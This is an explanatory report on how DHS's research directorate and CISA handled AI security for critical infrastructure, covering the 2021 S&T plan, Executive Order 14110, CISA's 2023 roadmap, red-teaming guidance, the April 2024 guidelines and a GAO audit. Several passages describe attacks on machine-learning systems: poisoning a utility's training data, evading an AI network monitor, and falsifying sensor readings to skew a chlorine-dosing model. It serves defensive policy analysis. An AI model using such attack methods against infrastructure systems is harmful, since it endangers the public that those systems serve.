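# The DHS Science and Technology Directorate, CISA and the AI Safety and Security Board

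## The research directorate, the cyber agency and the 2023 executive order

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) handles border security, disaster relief, transport security and the protection of the country's essential services. Its Science and Technology Directorate (S&T) researches the threats that artificial intelligence (AI) may bring. Another part of the department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), does much of the work of advising the companies that run power grids, banks, water systems and telephone networks. The question is how, and how much, the research informs that advice.

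DHS matters most for the period between October 2023 and January 2025, when an executive order from President Biden gave it a leading part in AI safety for infrastructure. During that period the department published guidance for operators and appointed a board of outside advisers. S&T was already doing AI research before the order and has continued since.

### Two agencies and 16 sectors

Congress created S&T in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, the same law that founded DHS. The directorate carries out basic and applied research, tests and evaluates technology, and advises the rest of the department on science. It does not regulate anyone. It mainly serves DHS's operating agencies, which the department calls components, such as the border agencies, the Coast Guard and CISA. It also serves what DHS documents call the Homeland Security Enterprise, a loose term for the state and local bodies,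 first responders and private partners that share the department's work. An electricity company would therefore usually encounter S&T's research after another agency had taken it up.

CISA is younger and much larger than S&T. Congress created it in November 2018 from an older DHS directorate and gave it two main jobs. It defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and can issue them binding orders, such as to fix a known flaw by a set date. It also coordinates the protection of infrastructure nationally, mostly by offering companies voluntary alerts, security assessments, exercises and guidance. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave CISA about $2.6 billion and S&T $831 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* of June 2026. CISA's funding supports up to 3,400 employees, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone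 Capabilities*.

Critical infrastructure, in US usage, means the systems and services whose failure would harm security, the economy or public health. The government sorts it into 16 sectors and gives each a lead, called a sector risk management agency. This is how President Biden confirmed the division in a national security memorandum of April 2024:

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| DHS, through CISA | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
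| DHS and the Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
| DHS and the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Department of Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of the Treasury | Financial services |
| Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
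| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

CISA leads half of the sectors, and S&T leads none. In most of the others, CISA has to work through a department with its own experts and industry relations. Leading a sector also does not mean regulating it. CISA leads the nuclear sector, for example, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the reactors.

### S&T's AI plan of August 2021

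The DHS Science and Technology Directorate (S&T) published its *S&T Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Strategic Plan* in 2021, more than two years before the executive order. The plan grew out of a working group that first met in the summer of 2020 and workshops that autumn with staff from across DHS. Its three goals are to invest in new AI research for homeland security, to help DHS components adopt AI tools that already work, and to hire and train people who understand the technology. To help components adopt tools, S&T would match the tools to their needs, run pilot studies and advise on purchases.

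The research proper falls under the first goal, where S&T named three objectives.

*Trustworthy AI* is the broadest and covers explaining how a system reached its output, protecting privacy, detecting bias, earning public trust and countering attacks on machine-learning models. S&T wanted lawyers and social scientists to work on these problems alongside engineers, partly because DHS uses AI in decisions about individuals, who may need an explanation they can contest.

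*Human-machine teaming* is research into how people and AI systems can best divide a task. S&T described AI as brittle and proposed to keep humans involved in its operation. S&T also wanted AI that could use data from many kinds of sensors and computer systems in real time.

*Secure cyberinfrastructure* is the objective closest to CISA's work. S&T justified it by noting that critical infrastructure sectors depend on cyberinfrastructure, which includes computing systems, data stores, networks and the people who run them. It proposed AI that could detect and track emerging cyber threats, methods for keeping models up to date, and ways to compute on sensitive data without exposing it. Most of these proposals use AI for defence, while the first objective covers the security of AI itself.

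S&T explained briefly that a machine-learning model derives its rules from training data, so an attacker who can corrupt the data can corrupt the rules. For example, if a water utility trains a model to flag abnormal pump readings, an attacker who adds doctored readings labelled as normal to the training set might teach the model to overlook the fault he intends to cause. An attacker can also leave the data alone and look for situations that it covers badly, or steal, spoof or modify the finished model. S&T promised research to "understand, prevent, and counter" such attacks. As a sign of progress, it named security mechanisms that make models harder to reverse engineer, or reconstruct from the outside.

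The plan's heading for this passage, "Counter Adversarial Uses of Machine Learning", is confusing because it suggests criminals who use AI, while the text beneath it concerns attacks on AI systems. S&T addressed hostile uses of AI separately under the second goal, where it offered to advise on countermeasures. An infrastructure operator has reason to worry about both, but the remedies differ, since better-guarded training data does not stop a convincing AI-written phishing email.

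The plan committed S&T to little. It attached no budget, deadline or named project to the research on attacks, and left the practical details to a later implementation plan. It also gave CISA no specific role in the work, although CISA was the obvious channel to the companies that might need the results. Still, it shows that S&T had recognised attacks on AI models as a research problem for homeland security by 2021, well before the White House asked DHS for advice on the subject.

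### What Executive Order 14110 asked of DHS

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. Section 4.3 set out a sequence of steps on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity.

The order first required the lead agencies and relevant regulators to assess the risks of using AI in their sectors. They had to send their assessments to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 90 days, by late January 2024, and at least once a year after that. They were to consider how using AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and how to reduce that vulnerability. The director of CISA was to coordinate with them on risks that cross sectors.

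The Secretary next had to produce safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators within 180 days of the order, by late April 2024. The guidelines had to draw on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary method for handling the risks of AI systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, published in January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern (settle who answers for AI risk), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (rank the risks and act on them).

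The guidelines were voluntary, but Biden intended federal agencies to make some or all of them mandatory. The national security adviser and the White House budget director were to coordinate the agencies' steps toward this within 240 days of the guidelines' completion. DHS finished the guidelines in April 2024, so that period ended in December, a few weeks before Biden left office.

The order also required the Secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, with members from companies, universities and government, to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. It set no deadline for establishing the board. The same section, 4.3, required the Treasury to report on how financial institutions should manage AI-related cyber risks. It also required the Defense and Homeland Security departments to each run a pilot project using AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

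Biden gave CISA's director a named role in section 4.3 but did not mention S&T. The Secretary could still have called on the directorate for any of these tasks, since advising the department on science is its job. But any use of S&T's research in the assessments or the guidelines depended on arrangements inside DHS.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new administration's policy. The revocation ended the duties still running, including the yearly sector assessments and the move towards mandatory guidelines, but did not by itself withdraw anything DHS had already published. S&T and CISA kept their powers, which come from Congress. The NIST framework predates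 the order and did not depend on it.

### S&T's AI work in 2025 and 2026

The directorate has new leadership and somewhat different interests. As of September 2026, Pedro Allende led S&T as under secretary for science and technology, and Samuel Howerton was chief scientist, according to *DHS finds a technology partner in the Energy Department* (Wilkinson, 2026). Julie Brewer has been deputy under secretary since 2023, serving under both administrations.

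For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $753.7 million for S&T, about 9% less than the $831.2 million Congress provided for 2026. Part of the drop reflects $54 million for research and related support that Congress moved to S&T in the 2026 appropriation, when it broke up the DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The administration wanted that office's research to go to a new unit inside CISA instead. The Congressional Research Service does not give a separate figure for S&T's AI work.

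Biosurveillance, the detection of biological, chemical and agricultural threats, is one of S&T's top three concerns, according to *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026). Howerton said in the article that he worried about biological agents escaping through malice, or through people who are "just kind of stupid as scientists can be sometimes". S&T is already testing detectors in the New York subway and is considering Austin, Miami and Seattle as further sites. In May 2026, DHS asked industry what AI could add to biosurveillance.

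In September S&T followed this with a competition, "Ready, Set…ID the Biothreat", which offers up to $999,990 in prizes. Entrants must write algorithms that detect signs of a biological threat in environmental metagenomic data, the mixed genetic material of everything living in a sample of, say, air or water. Most of that material is harmless, which makes the task hard. S&T also requires an explanation and a confidence level for each result, so that emergency officials can judge whether to act on it. According to *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (Camden, 2026), judges first assess proposals, then entrants build prototypes, and a blinded test decides the last stage. Entries were due by 14 October.

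S&T also tests technology for verifying identity remotely, under the name Remote Identity Validation Rally. Banks and government offices increasingly let people prove their identity from home by photographing a document and taking a selfie, and deepfakes (realistic synthetic images or video) threaten the reliability of these checks. In September 2026, S&T opened applications for an expanded round covering document checks, selfie matching, attack detection and the sharing of deepfake data, Newsroom America reported.

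S&T has also joined the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Energy Department that uses AI and high-performance computing to speed up science. When the programme extended its list of national challenges from 26 to 33 in July 2026, DHS contributed two. One is the early detection and attribution of biological threats. The other, "Software Understanding for National Security", is to develop AI tools that can check on their own whether software-controlled systems are safe and secure. That September, according to Wilkinson, Howerton told the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington that the Energy Department was also supporting longer-term DHS work on automated defence and on cyber-physical systems, in which computers control machinery.

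Of these projects, the software challenge and the cyber-physical work are the most relevant to infrastructure, because pumps, turbines and railway signals all run on software that their operators may not be able to inspect. Biodetection in a subway protects passengers more than the system itself. The identity tests would help a bank, though fraud is very different from the failure of a payment system. Some other projects involve a sector only through its workers. In October 2026, for example, S&T had first responders in El Paso try out a robot dog for hazardous operations, according to Newsroom America.

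Of these programmes, the identity tests come closest to what S&T promised in 2021 about attacks on machine-learning models. Presenting a fake face to a face-matching system is an attempt to spoof a model, and S&T is asking developers to detect it. None of the programmes described here has the stated aim of protecting AI that a utility or a hospital already runs. Funding shows some sign of moving towards infrastructure more generally. The administration's 2027 request for S&T's research account was $15 million higher than its request a year earlier, and the Congressional Research Service attributed the increase largely to new and enlarged projects in cybersecurity, infrastructure and national resilience.

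## Joint AI research and CISA's November 2023 roadmap

When S&T published its AI plan in August 2021, it was already working with CISA on a shared machine learning laboratory. The laboratory would have given S&T a direct way to get its research to CISA's analysts, and through them to the companies that run infrastructure.

### The shared laboratory and CAP-M

S&T and CISA called the project the Cybersecurity Laboratory, or CyLab. They had two recent attacks in mind. Hackers had entered government and company networks through a tampered update to SolarWinds software, and in May 2021 ransomware had halted the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *New DHS laboratory will shape the future of cybersecurity solutions* (2021) describes the agencies' plan for a secure environment, running on several commercial clouds, where people could share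 data and try out new security tools. The agencies wanted to start with cyber threats and later cover other threats to infrastructure.

CISA was to supply much of the data. According to Route Fifty's *Defending IT infrastructure with analytics* (2021), Preston Werntz, a data official at the agency, described a mixture of large structured collections and smaller, sometimes unstructured ones kept in separate places. Even the unclassified data could contain private information or sensitive details about infrastructure. CyLab would therefore be a "logical data warehouse", which lets users search separate data sets as if they were one. The team was also labelling the data in more detail so that researchers could tell which data suited which model. Werntz hoped this would limit drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when real-world conditions no longer resemble a model's training data.

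The planned tools covered every stage of a machine-learning project, from cataloguing and cleaning data to building a model and checking that it works. The plan also included language-processing software and computers powerful enough to train models. An analyst might, for example, train a model to recognise malware in network traffic and test it on new data before anyone relied on it.

DHS staff and contractors were the first intended users. Alexandria Phounsavath, who directed S&T's Data Analytics Technology Center, called including academic researchers a "stretch goal" because many of them lack security clearances and someone would have to decide which data they could see. She wanted to keep outside experts involved between emergencies. She said that there is a flurry of activity at first after an incident like Colonial Pipeline, and that CyLab should be able to sustain it.

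CISA's analysts would get the results by working in the laboratory themselves, because it was designed for taking tools from development to everyday use. Werntz said CISA was preparing policies for sharing finished models in machine-readable form with industry and infrastructure operators. S&T planned to share what it learned with the rest of DHS.

In January 2023 the project reappeared as the CISA Advanced Analytics Platform for Machine Learning, or CAP-M. Cyber Daily's *DHS and CISA get into the machine-learning cyber security sandbox game* (2023) identified it as the former CyLab. Edwards (2023) reported in *CISA, DHS S&T Directorate to Develop Analytics Ecosystem for Cybersecurity* that S&T would lead the project and CISA's staff would use the platform. The research plan still began with the cloud environment and the tools, but its third part was now to automate the "machine learning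 loop", presumably the cycle of gathering data, training a model, checking it and training it again. CISA also wanted a realistic copy of its working systems where it could test commercial products before buying them.

It is unclear whether S&T ever finished CAP-M. In 2021 Garfield Jones, CISA's associate chief of strategic technology, expected the laboratory to be operating in 2024, at first with basic machine-learning functions. S&T was still developing it in December 2023, according to FedScoop's *DHS seeks information for CISA analytics and machine learning project*. DHS had just asked companies whether they could supply access to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds that the platform used. CISA users already had such access through a contract with Arch Systems, worth about $3.5 million and due to expire in September 2024, according to Washington Technology's *CISA details search for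 cloud-enabled machine learning* (2023).

DHS's *Three-Cloud Provision for the CISA Advanced Analytics Platform For Machine Learning* (2023) was a request for information, which surveys the market but does not commit anyone to buy. DHS extended the deadline for replies three times, finally to 21 February 2024. It archived the notice on 30 September 2024, the month the existing contract was due to end. It is not publicly clear whether DHS then signed a new contract or whether CISA's analysts use the platform today.

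### How officials described the partnership in 2023

At a public discussion in April 2023, Jones called the relationship between CISA and S&T "extremely, extremely close", according to Nextgov's *DHS S&T and CISA Forge Deep Partnership in Emerging Tech R&D*. He said that S&T's research was producing more technology that was ready for use, and that CISA was helping to judge which technologies suited infrastructure and to prepare policies for them.

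CISA kept overall responsibility for the cyber applications from the joint work. Jones's priorities were detecting malware and other threats, and making the tools pleasant enough to use. Adam Cox, director of S&T's strategy and policy office, said the directorate's research also served emergency workers and helped protect "bridges and power stations and financial institutions". S&T often adapted technology that the Defense Department had already developed. Donald Coulter, a senior cybersecurity adviser, said S&T worked with CISA on data protection and the security of open-source software, and also passed technology to industry.

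The officials on the panel were describing their own cooperation, and in Nextgov's account none of them named a finished AI tool that had gone from S&T to CISA. They did agree that S&T would research and adapt technology and that CISA would decide how to use it in cyber defence.

The same month, Dimitri Kusnezov, who then headed S&T, warned that building AI into critical infrastructure would open new vulnerabilities that nobody yet understood well, according to Defense One's *DHS Is Trying to Predict How AI Will Be Used for Harm* (2023). That August, S&T's Sean Warnick shared a session on AI at the Chemical Security Summit with two officials from CISA, the agency responsible for the chemical sector, according to the slides for CISA's *Artificial Intelligence and Advancing Technology* (2023).

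### The roadmap's five lines of effort

CISA (2023) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* in November, the month after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The roadmap covered 2023 and 2024 and combined the tasks the order gave CISA with others the agency had chosen itself. In the announcement, CISA director Jen Easterly called AI "the most powerful technology of our lifetimes" and said it also presented enormous risks.

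In the roadmap, CISA regards AI systems as software and expects established software security practices to apply to them. It wanted AI developers to follow its "secure by design" principles, under which a product's maker takes responsibility for its security instead of leaving customers to patch it later. CISA had already been urging other software companies to do the same.

The agency sorted its plans into five lines of effort, each with a provisional measure of success:

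| Line of effort | Examples of what CISA promised | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work | Keep an inventory of its AI uses; write guidance for staff on generative AI | More responsible uses of AI across the agency |
| 2. Assure AI systems | Assess the risks of AI in infrastructure sectors; try out the process for disclosing software flaws on a flaw in an AI system | Closer adherence to CISA's guidance |
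| 3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | Set up JCDC.AI, a group for working with companies on threats to AI systems; publish material on emerging risks | Number of publications and engagements |
| 4. Work with other agencies, foreign partners and the public | Coordinate with the DHS AI Task Force; write security guidance jointly with other countries | Share of AI guidance and policy documents written with partners |
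| 5. Expand AI expertise in the workforce | Recruit interns, fellows and staff who know AI; train employees in its legal and ethical aspects | More AI expertise among staff |

The disclosure trial in the second line shows how CISA meant to extend existing practice to AI. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can report it privately, so that the maker can repair it before the details become public. With AI, the fault may lie in the training data or the finished model, and there may be no single line of code to correct. It is sensible to test whether the process can handle such flaws before a serious case arises. The risk assessment, objective 2.1 of the roadmap, also contributed to the guidelines for infrastructure operators that DHS published in April 2024.

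JCDC.AI was part of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA plans with companies and other partners. CISA hoped to use JCDC.AI to bring AI providers and infrastructure operators together to prepare for specific risks. It also planned tabletop exercises, in which participants would talk through their response to an imagined AI-enhanced attack.

The measures are the weakest part of the roadmap. They have no starting figures or targets, and the one for the third line counts CISA's own publications and meetings. An outsider could check whether CISA had published something but would struggle to tell whether a power station was safer as a result. CISA admitted that good measures were hard to find and left the more specific ones to its annual operating plans.

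### Where the roadmap called for research

Most of these promises needed staff time and meetings more than science. Three objectives, though, depended on research.

Under objective 1.3, CISA would closely coordinate AI research and development to fill gaps in what its missions needed. It also promised a "safe and secure AI testbed" and technical requirements for using AI in cybersecurity. The testbed sounds much like CAP-M, which S&T was then developing as a place for CISA to test software and build models. But CISA did not mention CAP-M in the roadmap or say whether the testbed would be a new platform.

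Under Objective 2.5, CISA would develop tools and techniques to harden and test AI systems, and would help add AI flaws to the National Vulnerability Database, the public federal catalogue of known software weaknesses. It also promised guidance on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system fail. The guidance would focus particularly on open-source software.

Objective 2.6 would bring AI into the secure-by-design programme and create "a research pipeline" to work out how best to support AI security in future. CISA did not explain who would do the research or how the results would reach developers.

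The roadmap's clearest opportunity for S&T is in the definitions at the back, where CISA divided AI security into the use of AI for cyber defence, the protection of AI systems, and threats from the hostile use of AI. CISA promised to work with "other parts of DHS" on researching, developing and buying tools to counter hostile uses, to protect both civilian federal agencies and critical infrastructure. For the protection of AI systems, it proposed applying traditional cybersecurity principles and mentioned no joint research, although S&T had itself proposed research on attacks against models in 2021.

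CISA did not name S&T in the roadmap. In an appendix on recent government policy, it listed the DHS AI strategy of 2020 and the department's 2023 policy on acquiring and using AI, but left out S&T's 2021 plan. For more on attacks against machine learning, it referred readers to NIST and to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that catalogues such attacks.

CISA and S&T may still have been cooperating. S&T is an obvious candidate for "other parts of DHS", and the request for cloud suppliers for CAP-M went out within weeks of the roadmap. But the roadmap gives no evidence that S&T had a part in any of the three research objectives. It assigned the directorate no task that anyone could later follow up on, and a utility engineer reading it would not have learned that DHS had researchers working on attacks against AI.

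### S&T's study of adversarial AI

CISA does list one piece of S&T's work on its *Partner AI Publications* web page, *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Threats*, subtitled "A DHS S&T Study". According to the page's one-sentence summary, S&T introduces the concepts of adversarial AI and explores future threats, their risks and ways to reduce them. The study is meant to help the department take a "risk-informed approach", which suggests that S&T wrote mainly for colleagues in DHS rather than for infrastructure companies.

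As in the heading from S&T's 2021 plan, "adversarial" could refer to attacks on AI systems or to hostile uses of AI. Kusnezov tended to use it broadly. In remarks that MeriTalk reported in autumn 2023, he called the adversarial side of AI "beyond a cyber problem" and spoke of foreign repression and threats to democratic institutions. He also worried that immigration officers might interview a deepfake. A study of that kind of threat would be of some use to a bank that verifies customers by video, but of little use to an engineer protecting a model that controls pumps.

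The page also links to President Trump's AI order of January 2025, so CISA was still directing readers to S&T's study after the change of administration. This is better evidence of a connection than anything in the roadmap, but a link on a list does not show whether CISA used the findings in its own advice.

### Red teaming, the playbook and the end of the roadmap

*AI Red Teaming*, published in November 2024, a year after the roadmap, set out CISA's approach to testing AI. Spring and Bawa, the agency's deputy chief AI officer and a strategic adviser, argued that red teaming is one part of a process called testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Engineers have used this process for more than 40 years to find out whether software does what its designers intended and is fit for its purpose. Since AI is software, Spring and Bawa reasoned, the same process should work for AI, and organisations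 need not build a separate one.

They answered three reasons people give for treating AI differently. The first is that AI can endanger people. They replied that ordinary software can too, and gave the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, a hard-to-reproduce error in which operations happen in the wrong order. The second is that AI may fail in situations its makers did not foresee. They pointed to automatic braking in cars, whose designers must already allow for slick roads and unexpected pedestrians.

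The third reason is that AI is unpredictable, so testers may need many attempts to catch a fault. Spring and Bawa replied that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic". This is their least convincing point. They cited Rice's theorem, a computer science result which implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. But the theorem limits what one can prove about programs, even those that do exactly the same thing on every run. Their practical example is better, and shows that small changes in input can have large effects in ordinary software too. In 2021 researchers found a flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, where changing a byte or so of incoming data could give an attacker full control of the machine.

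The argument is sound as advice on how to organise testing. A hospital that already tests its software should not set up a second department to test AI. The argument is less helpful on how to test a particular model. If an attacker has corrupted the training data, the code may still be flawless, and testers will have to find the inputs on which the model goes wrong. Spring and Bawa accepted that AI needs some different tools and encouraged the field to develop them. A research agency could help with that work.

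They named NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, as the partner for this work. CISA had joined the TRAINS Taskforce, a group led by NIST's AI Safety Institute that tests advanced AI models for national security risks. CISA would help the taskforce develop new evaluation methods and contribute its knowledge of cybersecurity testing. It was also working with NIST on standards for testing AI security. They did not mention S&T, so the published link for red-teaming research is to the Commerce Department, not to DHS's own laboratory staff.

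CISA also included AI systems in the security assessments it offered to federal agencies and outside organisations, and partners had begun asking it to run penetration tests, or simulated break-ins, on large language models. This work fulfilled part of the second line of effort. The promised guidance on red teaming was incomplete. Spring and Bawa explained where red teaming belongs in a testing programme but not how to attack a model, and they did not cover the special case of open-source AI.

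In January 2025 CISA released its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CDO Magazine described as guidance to help government agencies, companies and foreign partners share information about cyber threats to AI. Under the roadmap's third line of effort, CISA had promised to share such information through its partnerships. The playbook is a guide to cooperation and would not have required the research promised in objectives 2.5 and 2.6.

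CISA also continued its own use of AI, the roadmap's first line of effort. Later in 2025, its chief information officer, Bob Costello, described plans to speed up penetration testing with AI, try automated patching on low-risk systems and map the routes an attacker might take through a network, CDO Magazine reported. Costello said AI could already help staff tell important flaws from those that only had a high severity score.

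It is unclear whether CISA kept its more technical promises to build the testbed, create the research pipeline and run a trial disclosure of an AI flaw. It could have done any of these without announcing it. CISA meant to use its annual operating plans to define how it would judge them.

By April 2025 CISA had archived the roadmap, which covered only 2023 and 2024 and so was out of date. A political reason is also plausible, because three months earlier President Trump had revoked the executive order on which much of the roadmap was based. Archiving it did not withdraw the services and guidance that had come out of it.

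It is unclear whether CISA has written a successor to the roadmap. AFCEA's *CISA To Roll Out Several Initiatives in the Coming Days* reports that Nick Andersen, as the agency's acting director, announced further AI initiatives, including access to specific AI platforms for partners across the federal government. These would help civil servants use AI, one of the roadmap's aims, but they are separate measures rather than a new plan for protecting the AI that infrastructure companies run.

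## The April 2024 guidelines for infrastructure operators

On 29 April 2024, DHS published the safety and security guidelines that Executive Order 14110 required. The 28-page guidelines apply to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. CISA led the work for the department, according to a statement by its director, Jen Easterly, that MeriTalk reported.

### From sector assessments to guidelines

CISA started work within days of the order. Its National Risk Management Center, which identifies major risks to infrastructure, held a workshop with the sectors' lead agencies on 6 November 2023. In December it sent them a template for their risk assessments and a first list of risk categories. The fullest account of this process is *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

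The agencies had until 29 January 2024 to submit their assessments. They submitted 17, one for each sector and another for election infrastructure, such as voting machines and voter registration databases. Nearly all the agencies consulted industry first, and 17 of the 18 industry councils that answered GAO's questions said the lead agency had asked for their views on AI risk.

CISA then compared the assessments across sectors. The agencies had found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which CISA sorted into ten categories, from detecting unusual events to answering customers' questions. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, most of the common uses involved predictive AI, which uses data to forecast or classify. Operators had mainly added AI to tasks they had already partly automated, and used it less for work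 such as simulation, where results are less certain.

DHS based the guidelines on this comparison and on existing government policy. An Industrial Cyber article lists the Commerce Department, the lead agencies and independent regulators as DHS's partners. Neither the article nor GAO's audit mentions S&T. The directorate may have commented on drafts within DHS, but there is no sign that its research went into the guidelines.

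### Three categories of risk

*Attacks using AI* are physical attacks or cyberattacks that someone plans, automates or enlarges with AI, whether or not the victim uses AI. In August 2026, for example, federal agencies warned of hackers using AI-generated scripts against Siemens programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and other machinery in water and energy plants. The hackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). The agencies thought the hackers were probably scouting in preparation for later sabotage.

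*Attacks targeting AI systems* exploit the AI that an operator has installed. Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets* lists several kinds, including tampering with a model's data, interrupting its service and extracting a copy of the model. Another is evasion, where the attacker finds inputs that the trained model misjudges. For instance, an intruder in a pipeline company's network might vary their activity until the company's AI monitor stops flagging it.

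*Failures in AI design and implementation* can occur without an attacker. For example, a power company might train a demand-forecasting model on data from mild winters, then find that it badly underestimates demand in a severe freeze. Engineers call such a model brittle. Other failures come from poor maintenance, staff who trust a system too much, or a system so opaque that nobody can tell why it gave a particular answer.

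The categories are more useful than the phrase "adversarial AI", which DHS had used for both the first and the second. Operators can also see from them that keeping hackers out does not make a badly designed model safe.

### Govern, map, measure and manage

DHS arranged its advice under the four functions of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. The actions below come from Industrial Cyber and Reed's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*.

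| Function | What DHS advised operators to do |
|---|---|
| Govern | Take responsibility for safety and security outcomes and be open about them; set policies that cover an AI system's whole life |
| Map | List all current and proposed uses of AI; record the risks of each use under the three categories |
| Measure | Choose repeatable tests and metrics; keep testing systems for errors and vulnerabilities |
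| Manage | Rank the risks; regularly commit resources to reducing them; apply controls and maintain them |

Suppose a water utility buys software that reads the plant's sensors and recommends a chlorine dose, which a human operator accepts or rejects. Too little chlorine can leave dangerous microbes in the water, and too much can be harmful.

To *govern* the system, the utility makes the plant manager accountable for it. It also adopts a rule that the software may recommend a dose but not control the pump. Staff may switch the software off without asking the vendor.

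To *map* its AI, the utility lists the dosing software and any other AI it uses, such as a chatbot for billing questions. It then considers how dosing could go wrong. A criminal could use an AI-written email to trick an employee out of a password. An intruder could falsify the sensor readings so that the software recommends too little chlorine. A flood could make the river muddier than it ever was in the training data.

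To *measure* these risks, engineers run the software on several years of plant records, including storms, and compare its recommendations with laboratory results and the doses experienced staff chose. They feed it false readings to see how far the recommended dose could shift before anyone noticed. They repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model.

To *manage* the risks, the utility ranks them and decides which safeguards to pay for. It might install a second chlorine sensor that the software cannot access, set fixed dose limits in a separate controller, and have staff practise dosing by hand.

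The last step is difficult. The utility's engineers know the plant and the population it serves, so they can estimate the harm from a bad dose fairly well. They have much less idea how likely an intruder is to attack the model, which makes it hard to judge whether the second sensor is a better use of money than, for example, a new lock on the pump house.

Vendors complicate matters further, because the utility did not build the model and may never see its training data. DHS acknowledged that vendors would often have a major role in keeping AI safe. It told operators to find out where they depend on vendors and to "share and delineate mitigation responsibilities accordingly", as quoted in Duo's *DHS Releases AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*. Some of the guidelines apply to both operators and vendors. In practice, a utility and its vendor would need a contract that settles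 who tests updates, who reports flaws and who pays for repairs. A small utility has little bargaining power in such negotiations, and voluntary guidelines do not increase it.

WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, circulated the guidelines the week they were published. Outside specialists welcomed them but wanted more detail. In SC Media's *Defending infrastructure, securing systems key to CISA's new AI guidelines*, Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer at the security company AppOmni, called the strategic advice useful and asked for reference designs, configuration checklists and sample code. That seems a fair request, since the table above would not show a plant engineer how to test a dosing model.

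### What the auditors found

In December 2024 GAO published its audit of the 17 sector assessments. Its auditors drew six basic activities from federal guidance on risk and checked each assessment against them. None of the assessments fully covered all six.

| Activity | Assessments that fully covered it | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | Two were incomplete, one of them lacking its sources |
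| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | Only one estimated how likely the risks were |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None measured both the size and the probability of harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | One listed none |
| Match those measures to risks | 0 of 17 | Ten did not attempt it and seven did so only in part |

The agencies knew where their sectors used AI, and most could describe the threats, weak points and possible damage, but they had no way to say which risks mattered most. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable without saying what they were. GAO did not reveal which sector produced which assessment, because the contents might be sensitive.

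Lead agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that they had little data on a technology that kept changing. DHS was also partly responsible, because its template, which most agencies followed, did not cover the likelihood of a risk, the overall level of risk or how remedies matched risks. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, asking agencies to tie remedies to particular uses of AI and to attach percentages or rankings to risks. The new template still did not fully cover likelihood.

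GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix the remaining gaps and share the new guidance with every lead agency. DHS agreed and promised to finish by 31 March 2025, two months too late for the second round of assessments, due in January 2025. The duty to produce those assessments lapsed in January along with the executive order.

The recommendation remained open in 2026, according to GAO. In February of that year, the estimated completion date was 31 March 2027, two years later than DHS had first promised. DHS said a March 2025 executive order had led it to pause work under Biden's national security memorandum on infrastructure while the administration reviewed federal policy.

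### What the gaps mean for the guidelines

The audit undermines only part of the guidelines. The three categories do not depend on probabilities, and the four functions come from NIST. Keeping a human in charge of chlorine dosing is sensible even if an attack is unlikely to happen soon.

The third and fourth functions are a problem because DHS asked operators to measure and rank their AI risks when the federal agencies responsible for whole sectors had just failed to do the same. An individual utility has the advantage of knowing its own equipment and being able to test its own software. But it sees few attacks, possibly none, so it cannot work out from its own experience how often they happen.

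Laboratory research could help estimate likelihood, which GAO defines as the probability that a given threat can exploit a given weakness. Researchers could build a replica of a dosing system, have testers try to mislead the model, and count how often they succeed with and without the second sensor. A utility could use the results to decide which safeguards to buy. S&T's 2021 plan to study attacks on machine-learning models could have included such experiments.

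Laboratory work cannot show how often real attackers will try, so CISA would also need operators' reports of incidents and near misses, and intelligence on hostile groups. Some of this evidence will always be thin because serious attacks on infrastructure are rare. Even a rough ranking with wide margins of error would be more useful than a list in which every risk looks equally pressing.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

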